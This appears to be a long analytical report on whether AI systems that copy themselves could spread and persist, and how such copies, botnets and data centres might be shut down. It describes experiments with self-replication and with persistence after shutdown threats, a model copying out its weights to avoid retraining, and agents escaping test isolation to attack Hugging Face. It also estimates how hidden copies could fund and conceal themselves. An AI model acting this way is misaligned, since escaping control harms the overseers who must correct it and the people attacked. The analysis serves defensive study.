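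The researchers also ran a larger Google model, with 26 billion weights, by dividing it among 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory and held two of the model's layers, or stages of calculation. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. That is roughly 18 words a minute, slower than most people type.

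To test spreading, the researchers set up eight emulated Android devices (software imitations running on Google's servers) and left access to them unsecured. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, installed a working model on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that stronger models could do it too.

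GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself, because its own 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte. Even at 4 gigabytes per device, storing GLM-5.2 would fill about 250 devices and leave no room to run it. No model small enough to fit on one of these devices can yet manage the whole process reliably. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes Anthropic's summary that, for now, the smallest model able to replicate (the "floor") is larger than the largest model that cheap hardware can hold (the "ceiling").

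Anthropic projects that the two could meet by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate, which Zhou and Freeman call a rough estimate. Their test used unlocked devices, so it gives only an upper bound on success against real televisions. Palisade's results give some reason to take the trend seriously, since a Qwen model with 27 billion weights matched GPT-5.4 in its tests. But that model ran on a data-centre chip, at a speed that no group of television boxes could approach.

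Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* asked two outsiders for their views. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have guessed the summer of 2027, but said Anthropic might know more than he does. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear but was less impressed by the evidence, pointing out that the network was emulated and the break-in trivial. He also called the term self-replication "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because Anthropic's method splits a model across devices, which ordinary worms and viruses do not do. He thinks AI will mainly change who builds botnets.

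Bailey's point about splitting matters for survivability. Anthropic illustrated a large network using the size of Kimwolf, a criminal botnet that had infected more than two million devices, most of them Android television boxes. If each group of 15 boxes ran one copy of the 26-billion-weight model, two million boxes would run about 133,000 copies. Centrum.cz reports that their combined output would equal that of at most about 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many data centres use.

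One H100 replaces 50,000 television boxes, so the botnet of two million boxes is equivalent to only 40 H100s. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so anyone with a credit card could rent all 40 for $100 to $160 an hour. But those chips would fit in a few racks, and a single police raid or call to the provider could get them switched off, whereas police could not raid two million homes. An AI system that spread itself across such a botnet would give up nearly all its speed in return for being hard to find and remove.

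A system that needed only one surviving copy might accept that exchange, but one that aimed to do as much work as possible would probably prefer the data centre. A slow copy is also less dangerous. At 0.39 tokens a second, writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning and code takes about seven hours, and an agent may need many times that to break into a well-defended machine. Under the MX plan, each missile could be hidden in any of 23 shelters, whereas each of these copies would need 15 boxes working at once.

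Losing any one box would stop its group, so if one box in ten dropped out at random, only about 21% of the groups would still be complete. The remaining 1.8 million boxes could in principle regroup into 120,000 copies, but they would first have to find one another and reload the missing layers over home internet connections. The traffic between boxes could also reveal them.

Recovery would be slow as well. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Zhou and Freeman as expecting such a network to double in a matter of days. Centrum.cz reports that setting up inference alone took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150. If the doubling time were three days, a network that had lost 90% of its copies would need about ten days to replace them, compared with about three hours at the pace in Palisade's simulator. Defenders who could repeat such an attack every week would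 shrink the slow network over time, provided it could not learn to avoid them.

The study leaves out data centres, where copies would be much faster. Anthropic says its experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, though future systems might attempt it. A slow copy could perhaps use a network of television boxes as a refuge from which to try again, but it would eventually have to get into much better-guarded machines.

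### Copies that differ from their parent

Copies of a model's weights are exact, so they all have the same weaknesses. If defenders found an input that made the model malfunction, it might work on all 133,000 copies. Living things avoid this problem by varying, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes a test in November of whether language models could do the same.

Each of Hintze's models reproduced by writing a short program that trained a new model, rather than by copying its weights. The new model then wrote the program again, with occasional mistakes that the next generation inherited. Of every 20 offspring, 14 or 15 were exact copies. In the simplest version, every mistake was fatal because almost any change to a program breaks it. Longer programs with some unused text could carry harmless changes for several generations, and selection improved the models over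 time.

Five of nine leading commercial models could write a self-reproducing program that worked for at least two generations, but none of the smaller models Hintze ran locally could. The offspring had at most about 1.2 million weights and could do little except reproduce. Hintze found that a large model could not feasibly reproduce by teaching a successor, since even a very small practical model would need billions of tokens of training text and days of computing. He also expects that a current large model spreading secretly would be easy to detect because of the computing it needs.

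For now, the copies of a system that copied itself would be identical except for their notes. Variation among them would remove one shared weakness, but a copy with different goals might not continue the original's work.

### Motive and persistence

Palisade told its agents to break in and replicate, so its results cannot show whether a model would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues say this and distinguish capability from propensity, the tendency to try. They also report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though its measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

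Models have sometimes tried to copy themselves in experiments designed to elicit this behaviour. In a 2024 experiment summarised by Air and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an apparent chance to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Because the behaviour depended so heavily on what the model had learned about its circumstances, the experiment is better evidence that such a motive can arise than that it is common.

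*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report from Shanghai, gave its agents a less direct instruction. The agents ran as a service on a cluster (a group of linked computers managed together) and were told to keep the service available. An automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service to save resources. The agents could start new instances in the same place, where the process would keep removing them, or set up a separate deployment that the process did not touch.

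Of 21 model configurations, 18 launched at least one new instance in some runs, and many launched far more than they needed. The report describes this as a response to a threat to the agent's persistence, but a human engineer with the same instructions would also have started more instances, because the assigned goal was to keep the service running and more copies were an obvious way to do that. The test still modestly supports Omohundro's argument.

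According to the report on an earlier version of the experiment, threats of shutdown could lead some models to resume trying to replicate, even when their instructions prohibited it. These were 2025 models in an artificial setting. If stronger models behave the same way, threatening to delete a system might prompt it to copy itself, which would make the threat useless.

Conflict between agents can also look like self-preservation when it has another cause. SecurityWeek describes a test in which several agents were given contradictory instructions in the same environment. After four hours, every model had concluded that the others were deliberately blocking it and had tried to disable or outlast them. In a meaningful share of cases, the agents later recognised that the instructions were to blame, stopped fighting and recorded what they had done. Some also asked a human to step in. Explaining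 the problem to those agents would probably have worked better than threatening them.

Persistence is harder to test than copying, because the test needs someone who keeps trying to remove the copies. Palisade stopped its four-country chain while the last copy was still running, and the Toronto worm ran unopposed for a week. These tests can show that a model is able to install itself on an undefended machine, and they may understate that ability, since better harnesses could improve the results. They give almost no indication of how long a copy would last once the host machine's operator noticed it.

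The Shanghai experiment did at least include a process that kept removing copies. Most models did badly against it, and only seven of the 21 configurations ever moved to a deployment that was not being shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, moving in 70% of its runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash started the most surplus instances of any model but moved in only 20% of its runs. Mistral Small launched new instances in every run, but always in the deployment that was being shut down. All of these models are well behind current ones, which might move more often. The process removing copies was also only a script that acted on a single deployment, and whoever ran the cluster could have shut down the new deployment as well.

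## Observations: where AI systems run and how distributed software has been shut down

Most AI systems in everyday use run on chips that a few companies own, unlike the television boxes and simulated networks in those experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

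### Few owners, many buildings

The largest sites can draw as much power as a city. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle could draw about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene about 824. Epoch expects roughly one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. It also reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000 by May 2026.

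Even so, no single site holds much of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch's notes, as reposted in *Largest AI Data Center*, the largest site had the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s in March 2026, while chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20.2 million by the end of 2025. Destroying that site would have removed about 3% of the total. The few dozen large sites in Epoch's data that were operating at the time held only 26% between them. The rest was in smaller data centres, which are harder to find, or in places Epoch had not identified.

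Ownership of AI chips is therefore much more concentrated than their location. The five companies are all American, so the US government could reach most of the world's AI chips through legal orders to their owners. A foreign government without that authority would have to attack many separate buildings. Much of this hardware also does not run the best-known models. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that much of the world's AI computing power was not being used by the leading AI developers, though it expects their share to grow.

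### What a strong open model needs

An AI system that nobody controls would probably start from openly published weights, since anyone can download those. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that could spread unaided in Anthropic's test, has 744 billion weights. Storing each weight with fewer digits makes the file smaller but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

| Storage per weight | Memory for the weights | Chips with 80 GB each |
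|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 1,488 GB | 19 |
| 1 byte | 744 GB | 10 |
| Half a byte | 372 GB | 5 |

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a copy of GLM-5.2 running on ten chips would use about as much electricity as ten American homes. Epoch uses satellite images, building permits and cooling equipment to find data centres, and generally looks for sites planned to reach at least 100 megawatts, which is more than 5,000 times what one copy needs. A survey that can find every major training site would almost certainly miss a single copy in an ordinary office building.

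Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Palisade's break-in tests gave similar results. The best open Qwen model probably did better than Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but much worse than Opus 4.6.

Once weights are public, a developer cannot recall them, because downloaded copies keep working. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests to hosting sites, but the requests could not remove copies on people's own disks. A hosting site can block an exact copy by checking the file's digital fingerprint, but retraining the model slightly or storing the weights with fewer digits changes the fingerprint.

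### Training over separate sites

A hidden copy could run for years on the same weights, but it would fall behind as other models improved. It could download or steal a better model when one appeared. Training one itself would take far more hardware, which is easier to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large training sites appeal to governments as a means of control because the sites are easy to detect and have few owners. It also describes how training could spread out if large cloud companies linked their own sites or volunteers pooled their computers over the internet.

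Large companies already train single models across several data centres. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft, Google and others building interconnected sites that each use about a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a possible ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will enlarge single sites first. Such a run would be harder to destroy with one strike, although its owner could still stop the whole run.

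*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest training run by volunteers over the internet. Participants could join or leave freely, but each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, far more computing power than a home computer has. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so the run needed about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations.

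That is tiny by the standards of the leading developers. A site with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, running at a third of its theoretical peak speed, could do the same amount of arithmetic in about 16 minutes and about 8,000 times as much in 90 days. On a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the volunteers' model scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size from 2023. The result is respectable, since Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text, but it is about three years behind.

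Slow connections are the main difficulty in distributed training. Chips that train a model together normally exchange corrections to the weights after every step. For 72 billion weights, at four bytes each, a full set of corrections is 288 gigabytes and takes 38 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Lidin and colleagues had each participant take 30 steps alone, then send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 corrections, rounded to two bits each, and carry the remainder over to later rounds. This reduced each upload to about two gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds at the same speed, although each participant also had to download the others' uploads.

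*Agora* (2026) describes a training run in which 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. Because of slow links and mixed hardware, the run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one data centre, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same work. By the same rule of thumb, it was about 18 times smaller than the Covenant run.

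Each Covenant participant had the whole model and could have kept it. Lidin and colleagues later published the weights under the Apache licence, which is irrevocable. In *Agora*, each participant holds only one stage of the model, and no one ever has all the weights. If everyone holding a particular stage left without passing it on, the whole model would stop working.

The Covenant run was also less decentralised than its list of participants suggests. The participants exchanged their packages through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare, and a central program called a validator selected which contributions to use. Cloudflare could have halted the run by closing those accounts, at least until the participants found another way to exchange them.

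### Money and hardware for rogue copies

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, made an early estimate of how copies could support themselves outside the large data centres. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) describes a scenario in which a capable model's weights have got out and copies have begun to work for themselves. It finds no decisive barrier to the copies multiplying on a large scale.

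Their argument had three parts. First, the copies would need an income, possibly from email fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a company to send money. With 5% of that market, the copies would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Second, they would have to spend the money on chips, either renting or buying them through shell companies or buying gaming chips from ordinary shops. METR estimated that gaming chips provided about a tenth of the computing power then available for inference. Third, the copies would spread over many small clusters and use existing anonymity tools to hide most of them from the authorities.

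At $3 an hour, which is within the range in Palisade's study, renting one H100 costs about $26,000 a year. An income of $200 million a year would cover the rent on about 7,600 of them, enough for 760 copies of GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight. Those 7,600 chips are about 0.04% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, so renting them would hardly affect total demand. But the rental companies would have a name and a payment record for every chip.

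Experiments by Palisade, the Toronto team and Anthropic have since shown that models can install working copies on poorly defended machines, something METR had to assume. METR's assumptions about money and hiding are still largely untested. Nobody has published a trial in which an AI system supported itself for months by fraud, bought hardware through a shell company, and kept it hidden from investigators.

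These steps also hinder one another. Fraud on that scale creates victims, bank records and police investigations, so a system that commits more fraud to pay for more copies also gives investigators more evidence. Legitimate developers would also have far more chips to improve their own models and defences. METR's estimate is better evidence that a few hundred copies could cover their own costs than that millions could.

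### 1,200 agents with one owner

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved AI agents that nobody had told to work together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

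All of these agents worked from containers (isolated software environments) in OpenAI's own research system. The OpenAI incident report describes how one of them put a small control script on Hugging Face's machines. The script checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and took over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company. They used that container to run scripts and relay requests, which takes far less hardware than running a large model. The attack reached several companies, but the agents still depended on computers that OpenAI controlled.

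OpenAI had already disrupted the agents' communications once. On 5 July, it took Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, offline after heavy traffic crashed it. Earlier agents had been leaving notes for one another there. OpenAI removed the agents' shared password and switched to a clean version of Artifactory, which erased the old messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon new agents were communicating again. They soon began writing messages in folder names, which required only permission to install software.

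The quick recovery may be partly due to what the model had learned. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of the activity was in training while the earlier message board existed. If it learned the trick then, wiping the board would not have removed it, because every new agent would have had the knowledge in its weights.

Agents could also hand work on. The one that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger computing budget, which then directed hundreds of others. One copy was continuing another's work, and this depended on the notes as much as on the weights. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the group, which looks a little like Shulman's superorganism. But METR found that agents sometimes did this after concluding that the scoring system would disqualify them anyway,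 so they may have had little to lose.

The attack faded in two stages. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the most important coordinators had gone by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know what it was or why it ran. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the agents that were left, and had Modal shut them out of the container there. Some of them noticed that their passwords no longer worked and decided to wait. (METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warns that they made mistakes.)

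Killing the agents did not remove the stored key and code they had left in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running a different model, found the key and the code for using it, and used them to make themselves administrators again. No running copy had to survive for the later agents to continue where the earlier ones had stopped.

That intrusion set off an alarm, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own models might have attacked Hugging Face, which had locked them out a week earlier. OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything running on that family of models and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic.

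OpenAI controlled the systems the agents ran on and had the records, but it still took nine days to find every running version. It did so without having to persuade or threaten any agent. A government facing hidden copies would have none of these advantages.

### How botnets came down

Botnets are the closest precedent for hidden AI copies. Police and security companies have disrupted many botnets, usually without cleaning the infected machines one by one.

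GameOver Zeus, which stole bank passwords and spread ransomware, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers by 2014. It had no central command server that police could seize. Each infected computer kept a list of others and passed commands along, and if that failed, it tried a changing set of web addresses. In June 2014, an international operation led by the FBI blocked those addresses and fed false entries into the lists that all the infected computers relied on, so that they connected to machines the authorities controlled.

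Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware, depended on several hundred command servers around the world. In January 2021, police from eight countries jointly took control of these servers. They used Emotet's update system to send infected computers a program that removed the malware in April. Some of the people behind Emotet were still free, and by November its operators had rebuilt it by installing a new version on computers that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected.

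Mirai infected home routers and security cameras, many of which still had their factory passwords. Internet providers could clean up these devices because each one reached the internet through a provider. A 2019 study by Çetin and colleagues examined a provider that quarantined infected customers, blocking most of their internet access until they dealt with the infection. According to NDTV, which cites Anthropic's researchers, quarantine with notification cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when customers heard nothing. Restarting a device removes Mirai, which may explain why so many infections disappeared on their own.

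If infections disappear at a steady rate, clearing 92% in 14 days would shrink any network that takes longer than 3.8 days to double. At the slower rate, the network would shrink only if doubling took longer than 7.2 days. Anthropic's researchers expect a network of AI copies on household devices to double in a matter of days, so quarantine could decide whether it grew or died out. These figures hold only if every provider takes part and AI copies are as easy to remove as Mirai. A copy that survived a restart would probably be harder to clear.

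Kimwolf, the botnet of over two million devices that Anthropic cited as a size comparison, has been harder to shut down. After defenders repeatedly took down its command addresses in late 2025, its operators began publishing new ones on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no domain registrar can delete. Kimwolf also spread largely through services that sell access to people's home internet connections, which gave it a way into devices behind home routers. Google took action against one of the largest of these services in January 2026. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted the servers behind Kimwolf and three other botnets.

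| Case | Shared dependency | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face agents | Computers under OpenAI's control | OpenAI |
| GameOver Zeus | Trusted lists of other infected computers | Police and security researchers |
| Emotet | Command servers and update system | Police in eight countries |
| Mirai | Home internet providers | The providers |
| Kimwolf | Command addresses and home-connection services | Security companies, Google and police |

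### What AI copies would have in common

Most of these operations worked by cutting infected machines off from their operators. An ordinary bot does little without instructions, but an AI copy with its own weights and notes could decide what to do next. Seizing a command server would isolate such copies without stopping them. The same approach would work much better against the Toronto worm, because most of its copies had to send their queries to a few machines with AI chips.

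Copies that cooperate would still have to communicate, which lets defenders send them false messages, as the FBI did with GameOver Zeus. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran into impersonation on their own, and some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, though METR counted only 429 signed messages among tens of thousands. Better use of signatures would make false messages harder to plant, but a defender who captured a copy might also capture its signing key.

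Moving the weights is another weak point. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 takes about 1 hour 40 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, and nearly three and a half days from a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. An internet provider could easily notice that much traffic leaving a house. Inside a data centre it might look normal, and the provider would see nothing if someone carried the file on a disk.

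Power use reveals large sites but not small ones. A copy running on ten chips might stand out in a house, but hardly in a factory or office block. A thousand such copies in one building would need over ten megawatts, which someone would have to arrange with an electricity company. Spreading the copies across many buildings avoids this but requires many more leases, deliveries and internet connections.

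Scarce chips and payment accounts look like the most useful shared dependencies, at least for copies large enough to be dangerous. Few companies make the chips or rent them out, and their customers have to pay. If several rental companies compared payment records, they might connect hundreds of copies that had never exchanged a message. Copies running on stolen machines avoid the payments, but the machines' owners have good reason to notice when expensive chips slow down. Small models on household devices need neither scarce chips nor money, so internet providers would be the main defence against them.

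Cutting off these dependencies might not stop every copy. A copy on a disk in a drawer uses no power, sends no traffic and requires no payments. As with Emotet, someone who kept one could restart the system once the authorities had moved on.

### Data centres in war

Early in its 2022 invasion, Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile, according to a Microsoft report that June. Ukraine's parliament had changed the law only a week before the invasion to let government agencies store data with commercial cloud companies. Microsoft, one of those companies, credited the rapid move to data centres elsewhere in Europe with keeping government services running. The missile destroyed equipment, but Russia could not strike the new locations without attacking NATO countries.

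Commercial data centres came under attack in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Amazon's cloud division said drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The sites suffered fires, power loss and water damage from sprinklers. Amazon groups its sites in each region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The attack badly disrupted two of the three zones in the Emirates. Many services failed, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

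Customers who already had copies of their data elsewhere could do that fairly quickly, while others had to wait for repairs. An AI model is easy to protect by keeping copies elsewhere, since its weights fit on a few disks. The chips are harder to replace. If a site with the equivalent of 690,000 H100s were destroyed, its models could restart the same day in another country, but only on whatever chips were free there.

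## Strike models and crisis exercises: attacking scattered hardware

Some strategists want governments to threaten attacks on data centres to stop rivals from building AI that could overpower everyone else. A government that did this would know roughly where the largest targets are, and it would be threatening other governments rather than an AI system. The threat could still fail if the rival could move, protect or replace its chips quickly enough.

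### Threatening a rival's AI project

The best-known version comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In 2025 they described a policy they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate every other state. Rivals who saw such a project nearing success would therefore sabotage it, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to attempt such a project.

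Saboteurs could start by secretly tampering with a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and use missiles only as a last resort. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the deterrence argument by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also lists the energy infrastructure that training depends on as a possible target.

Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project once it looks dangerous, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur does not need to be identifiable, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever carries it out. This is mostly deterrence by denial, since the threatened state mainly stands to lose the project itself.

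The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues see a weakness here, because a government loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival that carried on would also have to pay for expensive defences and face further escalation. They add that MAIM only needs to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint. Both points depend on how much damage sabotage could do. If an attack would delay the rival by only a few weeks, neither the attack nor the threat of it would achieve much.

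*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that the policy as first described would give effective or stable deterrence. It compares MAIM with an older proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. That proposal assumes that outsiders can monitor AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent AI smarter than humans. MAIM relies on much the same assumption, and spreading a project over many sites would make both monitoring and interruption harder.

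### Digging in and spreading out

Hendrycks and Khoja think it would be difficult to protect the chips by putting them underground, because leading projects need data centres that are too large and give off too much heat. A site drawing one gigawatt, about as much as the largest ones today, turns nearly all of that power into heat. Removing it by evaporation alone would take about 400 kilograms of water a second, or 35,000 tonnes a day. Even if engineers built the halls under a mountain, a missile could still reach the power lines going in and the pipes, fans or cooling towers that let the heat out.

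A project is much harder to detect by its heat if it is split across many sites. A hundred sites drawing ten megawatts each produce as much heat in total as a single one-gigawatt site, but each could pass for an ordinary industrial building, and an attacker would have to find and hit all hundred. Splitting the project would slow training, however. At the efficiency of the volunteer-style run in *Agora*, a scattered project would need about 1.6 times as much computing power to do the same work, though a large company could afford better connections.

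*Against racing to AGI* takes this objection furthest. It predicts that progress at the frontier will eventually stop requiring large data centres, because algorithms will need less computing power, chips will improve, and training over separate sites will become easier. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that AI development is vulnerable now and that protecting it soon would make a developer much less competitive. Both claims could be right, in which case MAIM would work for a limited period, and its supporters would have to hope that states agree on inspections before scattered training becomes practical.

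Spreading hardware across many sites also does little to protect it against some kinds of sabotage. A hundred buildings training one model run the same code and share updates, so someone who corrupted the code could spoil the work in all of them at once. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, which makes such an attack look easier than bombing. However, developers can restore an earlier version of the model and repair the flaw each attack exposes. After a few such incidents, they might disconnect their most sensitive machines from outside networks.

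Analysts also disagree about whether AI projects should be hard to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, which they expect to help deter conflict. Under MAIM, states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and a state that hardened its projects after ignoring warnings and refusing to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. But companies already spread out their data centres for ordinary reasons, such as finding enough electricity or keeping services running during a fire, and a rival watching by satellite could easily mistake this for hardening.

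### How much delay a strike would buy

A quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese AI hardware estimates when each country would reach a chosen amount of effective compute, and how much an attack would delay it. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a new method that needs half as many calculations for the same result doubles the effective compute of every chip. The model starts with a forecast of how many chips each country will have and how they will be divided among sites. It assumes that the United States partly cuts off China's supply of foreign chips, so China's share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the strike.

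A much simpler calculation helps explain the model's main result. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year. An attacker could destroy 90% of the existing chips, permanently cut the output of new chips by 90%, or do both. The delay from each attack depends on how many more chips the country needs to finish its project.

| What the attacker destroys | Delay if the project is nearly finished (needs 5% more chips) | Delay if the project needs eight times as many chips |
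|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 11 months | 2 months |
| 90% of new production | 6 months | 3 years 2 months |
| Both | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months |

Destroying data centres does little to delay a project with a distant goal, because most of the chips it will use don't exist yet. Once a project has nearly all the chips it needs, destroying factories does little either. In the detailed model, too, destroying between half and 90% of the existing hardware barely changed the timetable. Attacks on the factories had a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but only if they came early. Attacking both added little to the maximum delay, though it kept strikes effective for longer.

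Better algorithms shorten all these delays. If they doubled what each chip could do every year, the delay of 3 years 4 months in the table would fall to 20 months. Destroying chips would also slow research into algorithms, since researchers need chips for experiments, but it could not undo discoveries they had already made.

In the strike model's most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the defender's chips, then 90% of the new ones every month. This works much better than a single strike, but it amounts to a continuous bombing campaign against a nuclear power. No attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years in any of the scenarios.

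After an attack, a government could also seize the surviving chips, give them to the leading project, and use them all for research. Before the attack, most of the country's AI chips belong to companies other than the leading developer, and that developer uses many of its own to serve customers. Suppose it holds 20% of the country's chips and, as in the strike model, uses 37% of its computing to serve customers. Its research then runs on 12.6% of the national total. The strike model assumes that the government can hand over 90% of the surviving chips.

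| Share of the country's chips destroyed | Research share without pooling | Research share after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | – |
| 50% | 6.3% | 45% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Every figure is a share of the national total before the attack. With these numbers, the leading project ends up with more research chips than it had before the attack unless the attacker destroys over 86% of the total. Customers would lose their services and other companies would lose their hardware, but the project the attacker wanted to stop would speed up. In the strike model, pooling nearly cancelled the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. The model's developer suggests that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, could backfire in the same way by frightening the American government into taking over the industry.

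The developer expects a serious attack to involve several dozen targets, counting factories as well as data centres. The factories are the easier part, since only about ten make or package the most advanced chips. Each data centre may contain several separate halls, so there would be more aim points than targets. If an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each of 40 targets, it would destroy 36 on average but have only a 1.5% chance of destroying all 40.

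China would find such an attack much harder than the United States would. It would have more sites to hit, and its forces are less able to strike far from home. It also depends on imported chips, some of them smuggled, so bombing the factories that supply American companies would damage its own projects. Any retaliation in kind would leave China further behind.

The model's target count may well be too low. The model assumes that most computing power will remain in very large clusters, so that a few dozen sites would hold the majority of it. In early 2026, however, destroying every large site in Epoch AI's data would still have left about three quarters of the world's AI computing power intact. This gives reason to doubt the assumption but doesn't refute it, because the figure isn't specific to the United States or China and the largest sites are growing quickly.

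Other assumptions favour the defender. The model assumes that the country under attack will keep building data centres at the planned rate, although few investors would want to pay for a new one after the last was destroyed. The model's developer concedes this and points out that a government could pay instead. Pooling also assumes that chips from many owners, in many buildings, can work together soon after a war begins. Setting up the wiring and software would take time, and some surviving sites would lack power.

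The three-year limit depends mainly on the model's forecast that AI systems will do more and more of the research themselves, so that algorithmic progress accelerates sharply as superintelligence approaches. Without this acceleration, the same attack could cause a longer delay. The model also covers only attacks on hardware, and leaves out the theft of research, the killing or recruitment of engineers, and long power cuts. Its general pattern seems more reliable than its estimate in years. Threatening to destroy chips gives an attacker little leverage while factories keep making more, because each chip can be destroyed only once.

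A delay of a year or two might be all that MAIM's supporters need, but it would have very little effect on a system that had already finished training. If an attack somehow destroyed 90% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, the rest could still run about 200,000 copies of GLM-5.2.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A government facing a rogue AI of that kind would not have a list of targets. Vox reports that the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer studied the problem because he kept hearing people propose "wild options" as though they were viable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses the feasibility and risks of three of them: setting off nuclear weapons high above the ground, shutting down the internet worldwide, and releasing specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose measures that one country could in principle carry out alone and quickly against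 a globally distributed AI that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. His assessment bears on whether a government could carry out a threat against such an AI, but not on whether the threat would restrain it.

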